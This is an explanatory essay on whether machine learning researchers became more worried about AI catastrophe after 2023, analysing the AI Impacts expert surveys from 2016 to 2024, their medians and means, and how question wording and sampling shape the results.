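# Whether machine learning researchers became more worried about AI catastrophe after 2023, and why

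## What is being measured, and the events of 2022 to 2026

Machine learning is the branch of computer science behind chatbots, image generators and most of what is now called artificial intelligence. Its programs learn from data, while older software followed rules written by programmers. Some machine learning researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome as bad as human extinction or the permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. In 2023 several of the field's most senior figures began to argue this in public. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google and warned about the technology. The same month, many of the best-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. More warnings followed, and by September 2026 the chief executives of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

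The longest-running survey of machine learning researchers gives little sign that they grew more worried in general, at least for the first year. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of advanced AI, the same figure as in 2016. In October 2023, after ChatGPT and the first round of warnings, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) again found a median of 5%, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, while the mean had fallen from 14% to 9%. Yet the 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task thirteen years sooner than the 2022 respondents had.

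So the public warnings multiplied while the typical anonymous estimate stayed the same. More than one explanation fits both facts, and whether researchers became more concerned depends largely on what "concern" means.

### Five meanings of concern

Journalists and academics report at least five different things as researchers' concern about AI.

The most literal measure is a *probability of catastrophe*, which AI Impacts collects with two kinds of question. The first, which later sections call the value question, asks respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extinction questions ask directly, in several wordings,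 for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disempowerment. Researchers informally call such a number "P(doom)", and individual answers cover almost the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) puts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, at effectively zero. Probabilities also can't be compared without knowing the period they cover. The safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* was talking about the next ten years, whereas the value question has no deadline.

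A researcher can also agree that *the risk deserves attention* without assigning it any particular probability, just as people who think a house fire very unlikely still buy smoke alarms. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the same wave that produced the 5% median, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it now has. But the survey defined safety research broadly. The definition included work on making models easier to interpret and, in one version of the question, work on bias, so a respondent could want more safety research without thinking about extinction. Respondents' ratings of eleven worrying scenarios, from deepfakes to engineered viruses, are similarly ambiguous. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a high rating might mean the respondent found the scenario likely, disastrous, or both.

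Asking researchers for their *chief worry* makes them rank risks against each other. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report an open question they put to more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, asking what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. They treat this as a corrective to the public emphasis on extinction, which is fair as a measure of priorities. But the result doesn't show how likely the other 97% thought a catastrophe was. Someone who puts extinction at 5% and a flood of fake news at near certainty could sensibly answer "fake news". The result also depends on how the answers were sorted. Another 4% fell into a separate category for alignment and control, which may include some worries that a different team would have counted as existential risk.

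The same mismatch between concern and perceived severity appears among people who study AI risk professionally. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of risks within their own specialities, then picked three top concerns from a list of 24. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Part of that gap may come from experts choosing risks outside their specialities, which they had not rated.

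*Support for a policy*, such as slowing AI down, also depends on a person's views about economics, geopolitics and the competence of regulators. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier systems, the most advanced ones. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), about 35% of respondents chose slower progress as the pace that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% chose faster. The two figures are hard to compare because AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. A real slowdown might not, and a person could support one that applied to every project but oppose one that bound only some of the competitors.

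Finally, *signing or speaking in public* is an act as well as an opinion. A researcher may lose goodwill at work or gain attention by doing it. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the one-sentence statement of May 2023, explains in its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it kept the text short for this reason. If that is right, some of the researchers who signed had already been worried for years, and the statement made their worry public without adding to it. The sentence calls for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so a researcher who put the risk at 1% could sign it as sincerely as one who put it at 50%. Later sections call a signature from an eminent researcher a senior endorsement.

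A researcher can score high on some of these measures and low on others. Suppose Mira, who works on machine translation at a university, fills in an anonymous form in 2023. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, twice the median, and says she wants more safety research. She worries most about fraud, because someone used a cloned voice to cheat her father. She opposes a slowdown, since she expects AI to speed up medicine and doubts that every country would take part. She has never signed an open letter. A journalist who saw her estimate could call her alarmed, while a colleague who looked through lists of signatures would think she wasn't worried. Suppose that in 2026 two people she admires publish a warning and she signs it. The count of public warnings then goes up by one, even though her estimate is still 10%.

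The example of Mira shows why a count of signatures and a median probability can diverge without anyone being dishonest or confused, though it is not evidence of what real researchers did. All five measures also capture only *expressed* concern, meaning what researchers write on a form or tell a reporter, which may differ from what they believe.

### Terms for reading the surveys

ESPAI is mainly a *repeated cross-section*, meaning that AI Impacts puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time. A *panel* surveys the same people again. If a hundred people become worried and a hundred others stop worrying, a cross-section shows no overall change, while a panel also shows that two hundred people changed their minds. Panels are harder to maintain because people move, lose interest or change their email address. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote again to everyone who had completed either of two earlier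 surveys, to build what it called a "matched panel". Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* comes from a newer panel, which in spring 2026 was forecasting, among other things, how long a software task AI would be able to complete.

The *median* is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the *mean* is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 54%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14%. If the most worried researcher comes down from 54% to 29%, the mean drops to 9% and the median stays at 5%. These invented answers reproduce the real ESPAI figures for 2022 and 2023, but the real respondents may have shifted in a different pattern. Similarly, if Mira had privately gone from 10% to 30%, the median would not have changed, because she was already above it. The median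 can therefore stay the same even if many people who were already worried change their answers. It is much less likely to stay the same if many more people move from below 5% to above it than the other way, although answers that cluster on round numbers can hide some of that movement too.

*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who ignore it. In 2023, 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that the effect is small, partly because the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. A steady bias would matter less for measuring change over time, since it would push every wave's results in the same direction. But a bias that grew or shrank between waves could create or hide a trend.

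The choice of respondents can greatly affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides an extreme case, in which the respondents selected themselves. Before a public event at Harvard University on AI and existential risk, audience members answered a question adapted from one of the ESPAI extinction questions. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023. The change in wording and the two or more years of AI progress between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on extinction are hardly a representative sample.

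A *composition effect* is a change in a group's average caused by a change in who belongs to it. If a hundred researchers' estimates average 5%, and a hundred newcomers join whose estimates average 15%, the group's average rises to 10% even though nobody has changed their mind. This could have happened in machine learning, because the field has grown fast. AI Impacts also changed its sampling, drawing its 2022 respondents from two conferences and its 2023 respondents from six venues.

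The last term is *confound*, a factor that changes along with the suspected cause and could produce the same result. If a doctor urges a town to get vaccinated in the same week that flu arrives, a rush to the clinic could be due to the doctor, the flu or both. It is similarly hard to tell whether Hinton and the others who gave public warnings changed researchers' views, because AI systems were improving rapidly at the same time.

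### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June to August 2022 | AI Impacts runs the 2022 ESPAI (12 June to 3 August; 738 responses) |
| November 2022 | The company OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a stronger model; the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google; the Center for AI Safety publishes the one-sentence extinction statement |
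| October 2023 | AI Impacts runs the 2023 ESPAI (11 to 24 October, including a pilot; 2,778 responses) |
| 2024 | AI Impacts runs the 2024 ESPAI (1,580 respondents) |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* |
| September 2026 | Prominent researchers back a warning of human extinction; AI company chiefs call for a slowdown |

The 2022 ESPAI wave closed almost four months before ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 wave opened more than four months after the extinction statement. The two product launches, the two letters and Hinton's departure all fell between these waves. No wave took place after ChatGPT's release but before the warnings, when it might have measured ChatGPT's effect without that of the warnings.

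The latest wave in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is from 2024, so the series does not yet cover the events of 2026. On 10 September 2026, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that leading figures, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had backed the Anthropic researcher's warning. That weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published on 14 September, reports that the executives' calls came just after a leading Anthropic researcher resigned.

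## The AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2024

The case that machine learning researchers did not grow more worried rests mostly on one figure, the 5% median in the ESPAI, which stayed the same across three waves over seven years. But that figure summarises the answers to only one of dozens of questions, and some of the other answers changed considerably. They didn't all change at the same time, or in the direction the public warnings might suggest.

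### Who answers which question

In 2016 and 2022, Grace's team invited authors from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the 2021 authors because it was sharing the email addresses with another survey. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to every author it could reach from all six venues.

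Grace and colleagues published a peer-reviewed report on the 2022 and 2023 waves in October 2025. They report that for the 2023 wave they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 messages bounced, 18,459 working addresses remained, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The 2022 wave had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%, and the 2016 wave had 352. Before the main 2023 mailing, the team ran a pilot that offered one small group $50 (or an equivalent gift to charity) and another group nothing. The paid group responded substantially more often, so the team decided to pay everyone.

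To keep the survey short (the team estimated a median of 16 minutes), the software gives most questions to a random subset of respondents. Everyone gets the value question and then one of the extinction questions. In 2023, about half got the first version of the extinction question, and the rest were split between two others. Because the groups are random, a difference between their answers probably comes from the wording. But some groups are small. In 2022, the team used two extinction questions, which got only 149 and 162 answers.

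The five outcomes in the value question are "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". Only the two extremes come with an example, which is rapid growth in human flourishing for "extremely good" and human extinction for "extremely bad". A respondent could therefore count other disasters, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, as extremely bad.

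The extinction questions omit the assumption about HLMI and the five options. The first version asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second asks for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems will cause such an outcome. The third, which the team added in 2023, repeats the first but adds a limit of 100 years.

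The forecast of when HLMI will arrive is based on three estimates from each respondent, each pairing a year with a probability, for instance a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Half of the respondents are given the probabilities and fill in the years, and the other half are given the years and fill in the probabilities. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, averages all the curves, and reports the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

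AI Impacts describes almost all of the 2023 questions as identical to those of 2022 and 2016, which makes it possible to compare the surveys. The table shows the main results. The 2016 risk figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the means for the extinction questions come from Grace and colleagues' January 2024 preprint. A dash marks a figure missing from the team's published comparisons between surveys.

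| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| "Extremely good" outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, median (mean) | – | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| The same, through loss of control, median (mean) | – | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
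| The same as the first version, within 100 years, median (mean) | – | – | 5% (14.4%) |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Call the alignment problem at least "very important" | lower than in 2022 | similar to 2023 | 54% |
| Year by which HLMI is 50% likely | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Respondents' estimates varied widely around the 5% figure. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction.

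### What changed before ChatGPT

The clearest rise in concern in the surveys came between 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, and then to 70% in 2023. ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 can't have caused the 19-point rise between the first two surveys, because the 2022 survey closed in August, before ChatGPT was released.

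The samples for this question were small, with 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise between them is too large to be explained by chance. If opinion had not changed, random samples of that size would differ by that much roughly once in ten thousand tries. The 2-point rise from 2022 to 2023 is within the margin of error. Even with 1,329 answers in 2023, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8, which is compatible with a modest increase after ChatGPT but not with another as large as the first. Half of the 2023 respondents saw a new example of safety research, on bias in AI models, but this doesn't affect the comparison much because the two halves gave nearly the same answers.

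Views on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, followed the same course. The survey introduces the problem with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents in 2022 rated it as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents in 2016 had. In 2023, 41% called it very important, another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents in both years generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. This fairly relaxed position would make sense for someone who believed that the problem was real but that the time to work on it had not come, or that nobody yet knew how to make progress.

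On the value question, the median probability for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later waves, while the median for the worst outcome stayed the same. Some of the probability that left the best outcome may have gone to mildly bad ones. The median for "on balance bad" was 10% in 2016 and 15% in 2023 among both university and industry respondents. The medians can't show exactly where the probability went, because they needn't add up to 100% (the five from 2016 add up to 80%). Still, Grace and colleagues seem right to say that researchers became somewhat less optimistic between 2016 and 2022.

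Some of this may be a composition effect, since the two groups of authors were six years apart.

### A fall that the median didn't register

On the value question, the share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though the median stayed at 5%.

The median answer was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, even though the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median is the middle answer when answers are sorted by size. In 2023, 42% of respondents answered less than 5%, and another 20% answered at least 5% but less than 10%, so the middle answer came from the second group. Most of that group presumably answered 5%, since people like round numbers. In 2022, slightly less than half of respondents answered 10% or more, so the middle answer was again below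 10%.

A stable median is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks. The median would have been 5% with anywhere from 0 to 49 people in the last group, as long as fewer than half of the line stood below 5%. In 2022 the group was near its upper limit, with about 268 of the 559 answers to the value question at 10% or higher. The median would have been 10% if there had been 280. If a dozen respondents had written 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled between 2016 and 2022, then halved in 2023.

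The drop of 10 points could still be an accident of who happened to answer. The usual test for two proportions starts by assuming that nothing changed, and works out how often chance alone would produce a gap of this size:

- Number of answers: 559 in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023.
- Share giving at least 10% in the two waves together: (268 + 1,028) ÷ 3,263 ≈ 0.397.
- Standard error of the difference, meaning its typical size from chance alone: √[0.397 × 0.603 × (1/559 + 1/2,704)] ≈ 0.023.
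- Observed difference divided by standard error: 0.10 ÷ 0.023 ≈ 4.4.

Chance alone would produce a result that far from zero about once in 90,000 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 5.5 to 14.5 points. Nobody chose the comparison at the 10% threshold in advance as the main test, and with dozens of questions, a few will seem to change by chance. But the result would still be well within the usual standard for statistical significance after a strict correction for the number of questions.

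The calculation treats both sets of respondents as random samples from the same population, which they aren't. Most people invited never responded, and the 2023 wave covered four extra venues. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions, but the detailed comparison they published covers forecast dates and omits the value question.

Respondents were also less likely to finish the survey in 2022 (73%) than in 2023 (95%), and 179 of the 738 people in the 2022 wave have no answer to the value question in the analysis. If those who gave up were less worried than those who carried on, the 2022 figure of 48% is too high. But only an extreme difference could explain the whole fall. For the true 2022 figure to be 38%, only about 12 of the 179 people with no answer (7%) could have answered 10% or more. Missing answers could more easily explain part of the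 fall.

The extinction questions are a stronger reason for doubt. If researchers had become less afraid of catastrophe, these answers should have gone down too, but they hardly moved. The mean for the first version went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for the loss-of-control version went from 20.5% to 19.4%. The average change across the two questions is close to zero. Based on the standard deviations in the preprint, its rough 95% interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of slightly less than 3, whereas the mean on the value question fell by 5.

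This is hard to reconcile with nearly any simple explanation, because respondents answered the value question and an extinction question in the same sitting. If the 2023 sample had just contained calmer people, because of the new venues or the higher completion rate, both kinds of answer should have dropped. The same is true if fear had really declined across the field. That leaves explanations particular to the value question, which makes respondents divide a fixed 100% among outcomes. In 2023 the mean for "extremely good" also fell slightly, so people were putting more of their 100% on the middling outcomes. Perhaps a year of using chatbots had made AI seem more like an ordinary technology, with ordinary benefits and harms, but that is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the same people's estimates of extinction held up.

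The 38% also depends on the question. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment in the first version, 51% in the loss-of-control version and 41% in the version with a 100-year limit. (The reports sometimes have "greater than 10%" for these shares, but that can't be right for the loss-of-control version. If 51% of the answers had been above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too, and it was exactly 10%.)

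These comparisons show no rise in estimated risk between summer 2022 and autumn 2023. Because so few people answered the extinction questions in 2022, an increase of 2 or 3 points in the average answer could have gone undetected, but an increase of 5 points or more is very unlikely.

### Thirteen years sooner

Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved far more over the same period. The year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022) first gave the 2022 date as 2059, which the team later recalculated as 2060. It correctly described the wait as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years had passed between the two surveys.

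Several comparisons support the 2023 shift toward earlier dates for HLMI. Among respondents who were given fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found a difference of about 12.5 years between the two waves (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4), using a test that sets aside the most extreme answers. In 2023, respondents given fixed years put HLMI 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Even the longer estimate was shorter than the 37 years that both groups together had given in 2022. Including new venues made little difference, since forecasts from researchers who published there differed by about three months from those of NeurIPS and ICML researchers.

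Researchers expected powerful AI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, but how much sooner varied a lot by question, and other forecasts suggest a less sweeping change. For 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the expected date moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance went from 2029 to 2027, which was still later than the 2025 of the 2016 survey. Among a separate group asked when machines could do every occupation, the 50% date moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but this was only about two decades earlier than the 2016 respondents' date in the late 2130s.

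The 13-year shift in the HLMI date and the unchanged 5% risk estimate are different kinds of summary, so comparing them doesn't show that researchers updated on capabilities and ignored the danger. The HLMI date comes from an average of all respondents' curves, so it shifts when people anywhere in the range change their answers. The 5% is a median, and it stayed the same even though the share of worried respondents fell by 10 points. Comparing averages with averages gives a stranger picture, in which HLMI came 13 years closer, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the means for extinction stayed roughly level.

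An earlier date for HLMI also doesn't have to mean a worse outcome. Respondents answer the value question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, so someone could move their forecast from 2060 to 2047 and have no reason to change their answer about how good or bad its effects would be. The first two extinction questions have no deadline, so an earlier date doesn't have to change those answers either. To conclude that earlier HLMI is more dangerous, a researcher needs a further belief, for example that safety work needs a certain number of years and will now not get them. Many people who warn about AI believe something like this, but the survey has no question that would show how many respondents did in 2022 or 2023.

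The surveys also included questions about whether AI would improve very fast once it could do research on itself, which is another part of the argument for catastrophe. The answers hardly changed across the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves. In all three, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic acceleration in technological progress within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The median chance of machines becoming vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of HLMI was 10% each time. When asked whether the argument for such an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct, the median respondent chose "about even" each time. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' views about when HLMI would arrive much more than their views about what would happen next.

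The team also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59% of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". In October 2023, five months after Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement, 55% did. Respondents may have taken "people" to mean the general public and not Hinton, so the question doesn't measure their opinion of the warnings. But if the warnings had persuaded many researchers that public fears were well founded, the share would probably have fallen further.

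Several questions about the nature of future AI were new in 2023, so the answers can't be compared with earlier surveys, though they give later ones a baseline. In one question, respondents rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance", and it is also the trait that matters most to a well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. In another question, about typical AI systems in 2028, only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

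### Senior researchers in the survey

Although the best-known warnings of 2023 came from eminent scientists, that year's survey offers little evidence that senior researchers in general were more worried than their juniors. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The figure was 59% among those with more than 1,000 citations, 56% among those with more than 10,000, and 48% among those who had worked in their current field for at least twenty years.

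People who have thought more about the subject might differ more, but the published figures for them conflict. In one appendix table, Grace and colleagues report that among respondents who had thought at least "a lot" about how smarter-than-human machines would affect society, 71% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In another table, the median for respondents who had thought more is 5%. If 71% of a group's answers are above 10%, its median must also be above 10%, so the two figures can't both be right unless the tables group respondents differently.

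Judging by the overall results, the 71% appears to be the mistake. That group had 1,113 members, so 71% of it is about 790 people. About 211 more come from the respondents who had thought little or very little about the matter, 34% of whom went above 10%. Together they would account for almost all of the 1,028 respondents in the survey who gave 10% or more, leaving almost nobody from the hundreds who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. The medians for the extinction questions are more believable, at 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less. The team acknowledges that this gap could arise because thinking about AI risk makes people worried or because worried people spend more time thinking about it.

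### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts has published the fourth wave as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to a short summary, the survey covers how fast AI will progress, what advanced systems will be like and what effects they will have. The summary also calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents that the same page lists for 2023.

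The summary gives no probability of extinction or of an extremely bad outcome, no date for HLMI and no response rate. "Sooner than we thought" suggests that forecasts of advanced AI moved earlier again. "Unsafe" is less informative because it would also have fit the 2023 results, when the median estimate of an extremely bad outcome was the same as in 2016. The title and summary don't show whether researchers' estimates of the risk rose, fell or stayed level after October 2023.

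## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, researchers' median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe was 5% or 10%, depending on which extinction question they were asked. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the wording most likely explains the difference. The argument that concern stayed level relies on the same kind of figure, so it matters how much wording can change it.

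### A narrower event with a higher probability

The general version of the question, which covers an AI catastrophe by any route, had a median answer of 5%, and 47% of its respondents answered 10% or more. The loss-of-control version had a median of 10%, and 51% of its respondents answered 10% or more. The general version with a 100-year limit had a median of 5%, and 41% of its respondents answered 10% or more.

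The time limit lowered the share of high answers, as it should, since a catastrophe within a century is also a catastrophe at some point. Naming loss of control should have lowered the answers too. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe (a war that people fight with AI weapons is another), so a catastrophe through loss of control can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the average answer was 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for any AI catastrophe. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 135 tries, and Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2022.

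Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But because respondents were assigned to a version at random, those who answered the general version would probably have given higher numbers if they had seen the other one.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wonders whether the conjunction fallacy explains why respondents gave extinction a higher probability when the question mentioned "inability to control". In a famous demonstration of the fallacy by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, subjects read about a woman with a history of activism, and many judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A specific story is easier to picture than a general category, and "inability to control" suggests how extinction could happen. Mowshowitz also raises the opposite possibility, that the phrase made people think properly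 about a danger they had been ignoring, which would make the higher number the more considered one. Or some respondents may have misread the question as asking how likely extinction is if humans can't control advanced AI. The published averages are consistent with all three explanations.

On any of these readings, the choice of phrase changed the average by about three points, while the change from 2022 to 2023 within each version was about one point or less. Comparing the general version in 2022 with the loss-of-control version in 2023 would make it look as if the median had doubled over the period in which ChatGPT was released.

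The answers to the value question are even harder to reconcile with the others. Respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome an average probability of 9%, although that category should include both extinction and permanent disempowerment. They also had to assume that HLMI would exist, which should raise the risk if it has any effect. The average may be lower because the value question lists the other possible outcomes, so a pessimist can put much of their 100% on "on balance bad", whereas the extinction questions have a single blank to fill in.

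It is also unclear how much of these numbers refers to literal extinction. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says some evidence suggests the fraction is low, since some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity therefore overstate what respondents said.

### Round numbers and very small ones

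The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the effect of the wording. Mowshowitz points out that almost nobody answers 7%, so a four-point difference in the share of high answers was enough to double the median. He suggests the "real" median is more like 8%, which is a reasonable way to smooth out the jump, though few respondents gave that number.

Rounding also hides changes of mind. A researcher whose private estimate rose from 4% to 7% between two surveys might well write 5% both times, in which case even a panel survey would not detect the change.

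Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from a 2023 forecasting study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Some first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way, roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

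If the answer format affects researchers as it does college graduates, the 5% could be mostly a product of that format. Grace thinks this is unlikely. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and that it would be odd if those answers were sincere but people who answered 5% really meant something tiny.

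This is a good reply to the idea that people round tiny beliefs up to 5%. But many respondents may have had no number in mind until the survey asked for one, in which case the scale and the examples could have shaped their answers. Grace's other evidence is more direct. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI have presumably come across other small risks, and they don't give lower estimates than their colleagues, though they may have thought about the subject because they were worried. Researchers' training in statistics may also make them less prone to the effect, and Grace knows of only one study that has found it.

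### Every task, every job

The largest wording effect in ESPAI concerns dates. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI), and others when machines will be able to do the work of every occupation ("full automation of labor"). Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. In 2023, however, respondents put the 50% date at 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all jobs.

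Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. The median respondent asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent asked about full automation of labour gave it a 10% chance within 50 years. Adamczewski treats the two as framings of a single question and pools them, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 results, seven gave a date for at least one of the two. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and one gave both.

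Nobody has a convincing explanation. Grace and colleagues suggest two possibilities. Some respondents may have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility, or they may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews several explanations and finds none completely satisfactory.

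Question order is one of the better candidate explanations. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all of them. In AI Impacts' *some survey results*, a 2017 post about the first survey, Grace wrote that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts". But the people who considered specific jobs also got a different final question, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. AI Impacts could isolate it by asking a random group about the four jobs before the HLMI question.

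The order of the questions might also have affected the risk estimates. AI Impacts reports changing the order and flow of the questions between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, half of the respondents rated a new list of eleven worrying scenarios before they reached the value question. Rating so many lesser harms may have led them to assign more probability to middling outcomes, which might help explain why the average for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% while the extinction answers, which came at the end of the survey, stayed level. This can't be the whole explanation, because only half of the respondents saw the list first, and their average would have had to fall to about 4% to produce the entire drop. The split was random and the anonymised answers are public, so anyone could test this by comparing the two halves.

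### The dispute over suggestive questions

Some researchers object to the extinction questions altogether. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He says the survey promotes "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and leaves unclear what the imagined AI can do and when. He thinks such vague ideas are dangerous because they distract from more urgent problems AI already causes. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He argues that they take for granted that AI poses an existential threat, partly because some of them require respondents to assume that HLMI will be built.

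Grace replied that knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern is important enough to deserve at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of other subjects. In the FAQ she adds that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, which would be reassuring to the public if it were true. She also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because deciding to regulate a technology or to rush it means betting on what it will do.

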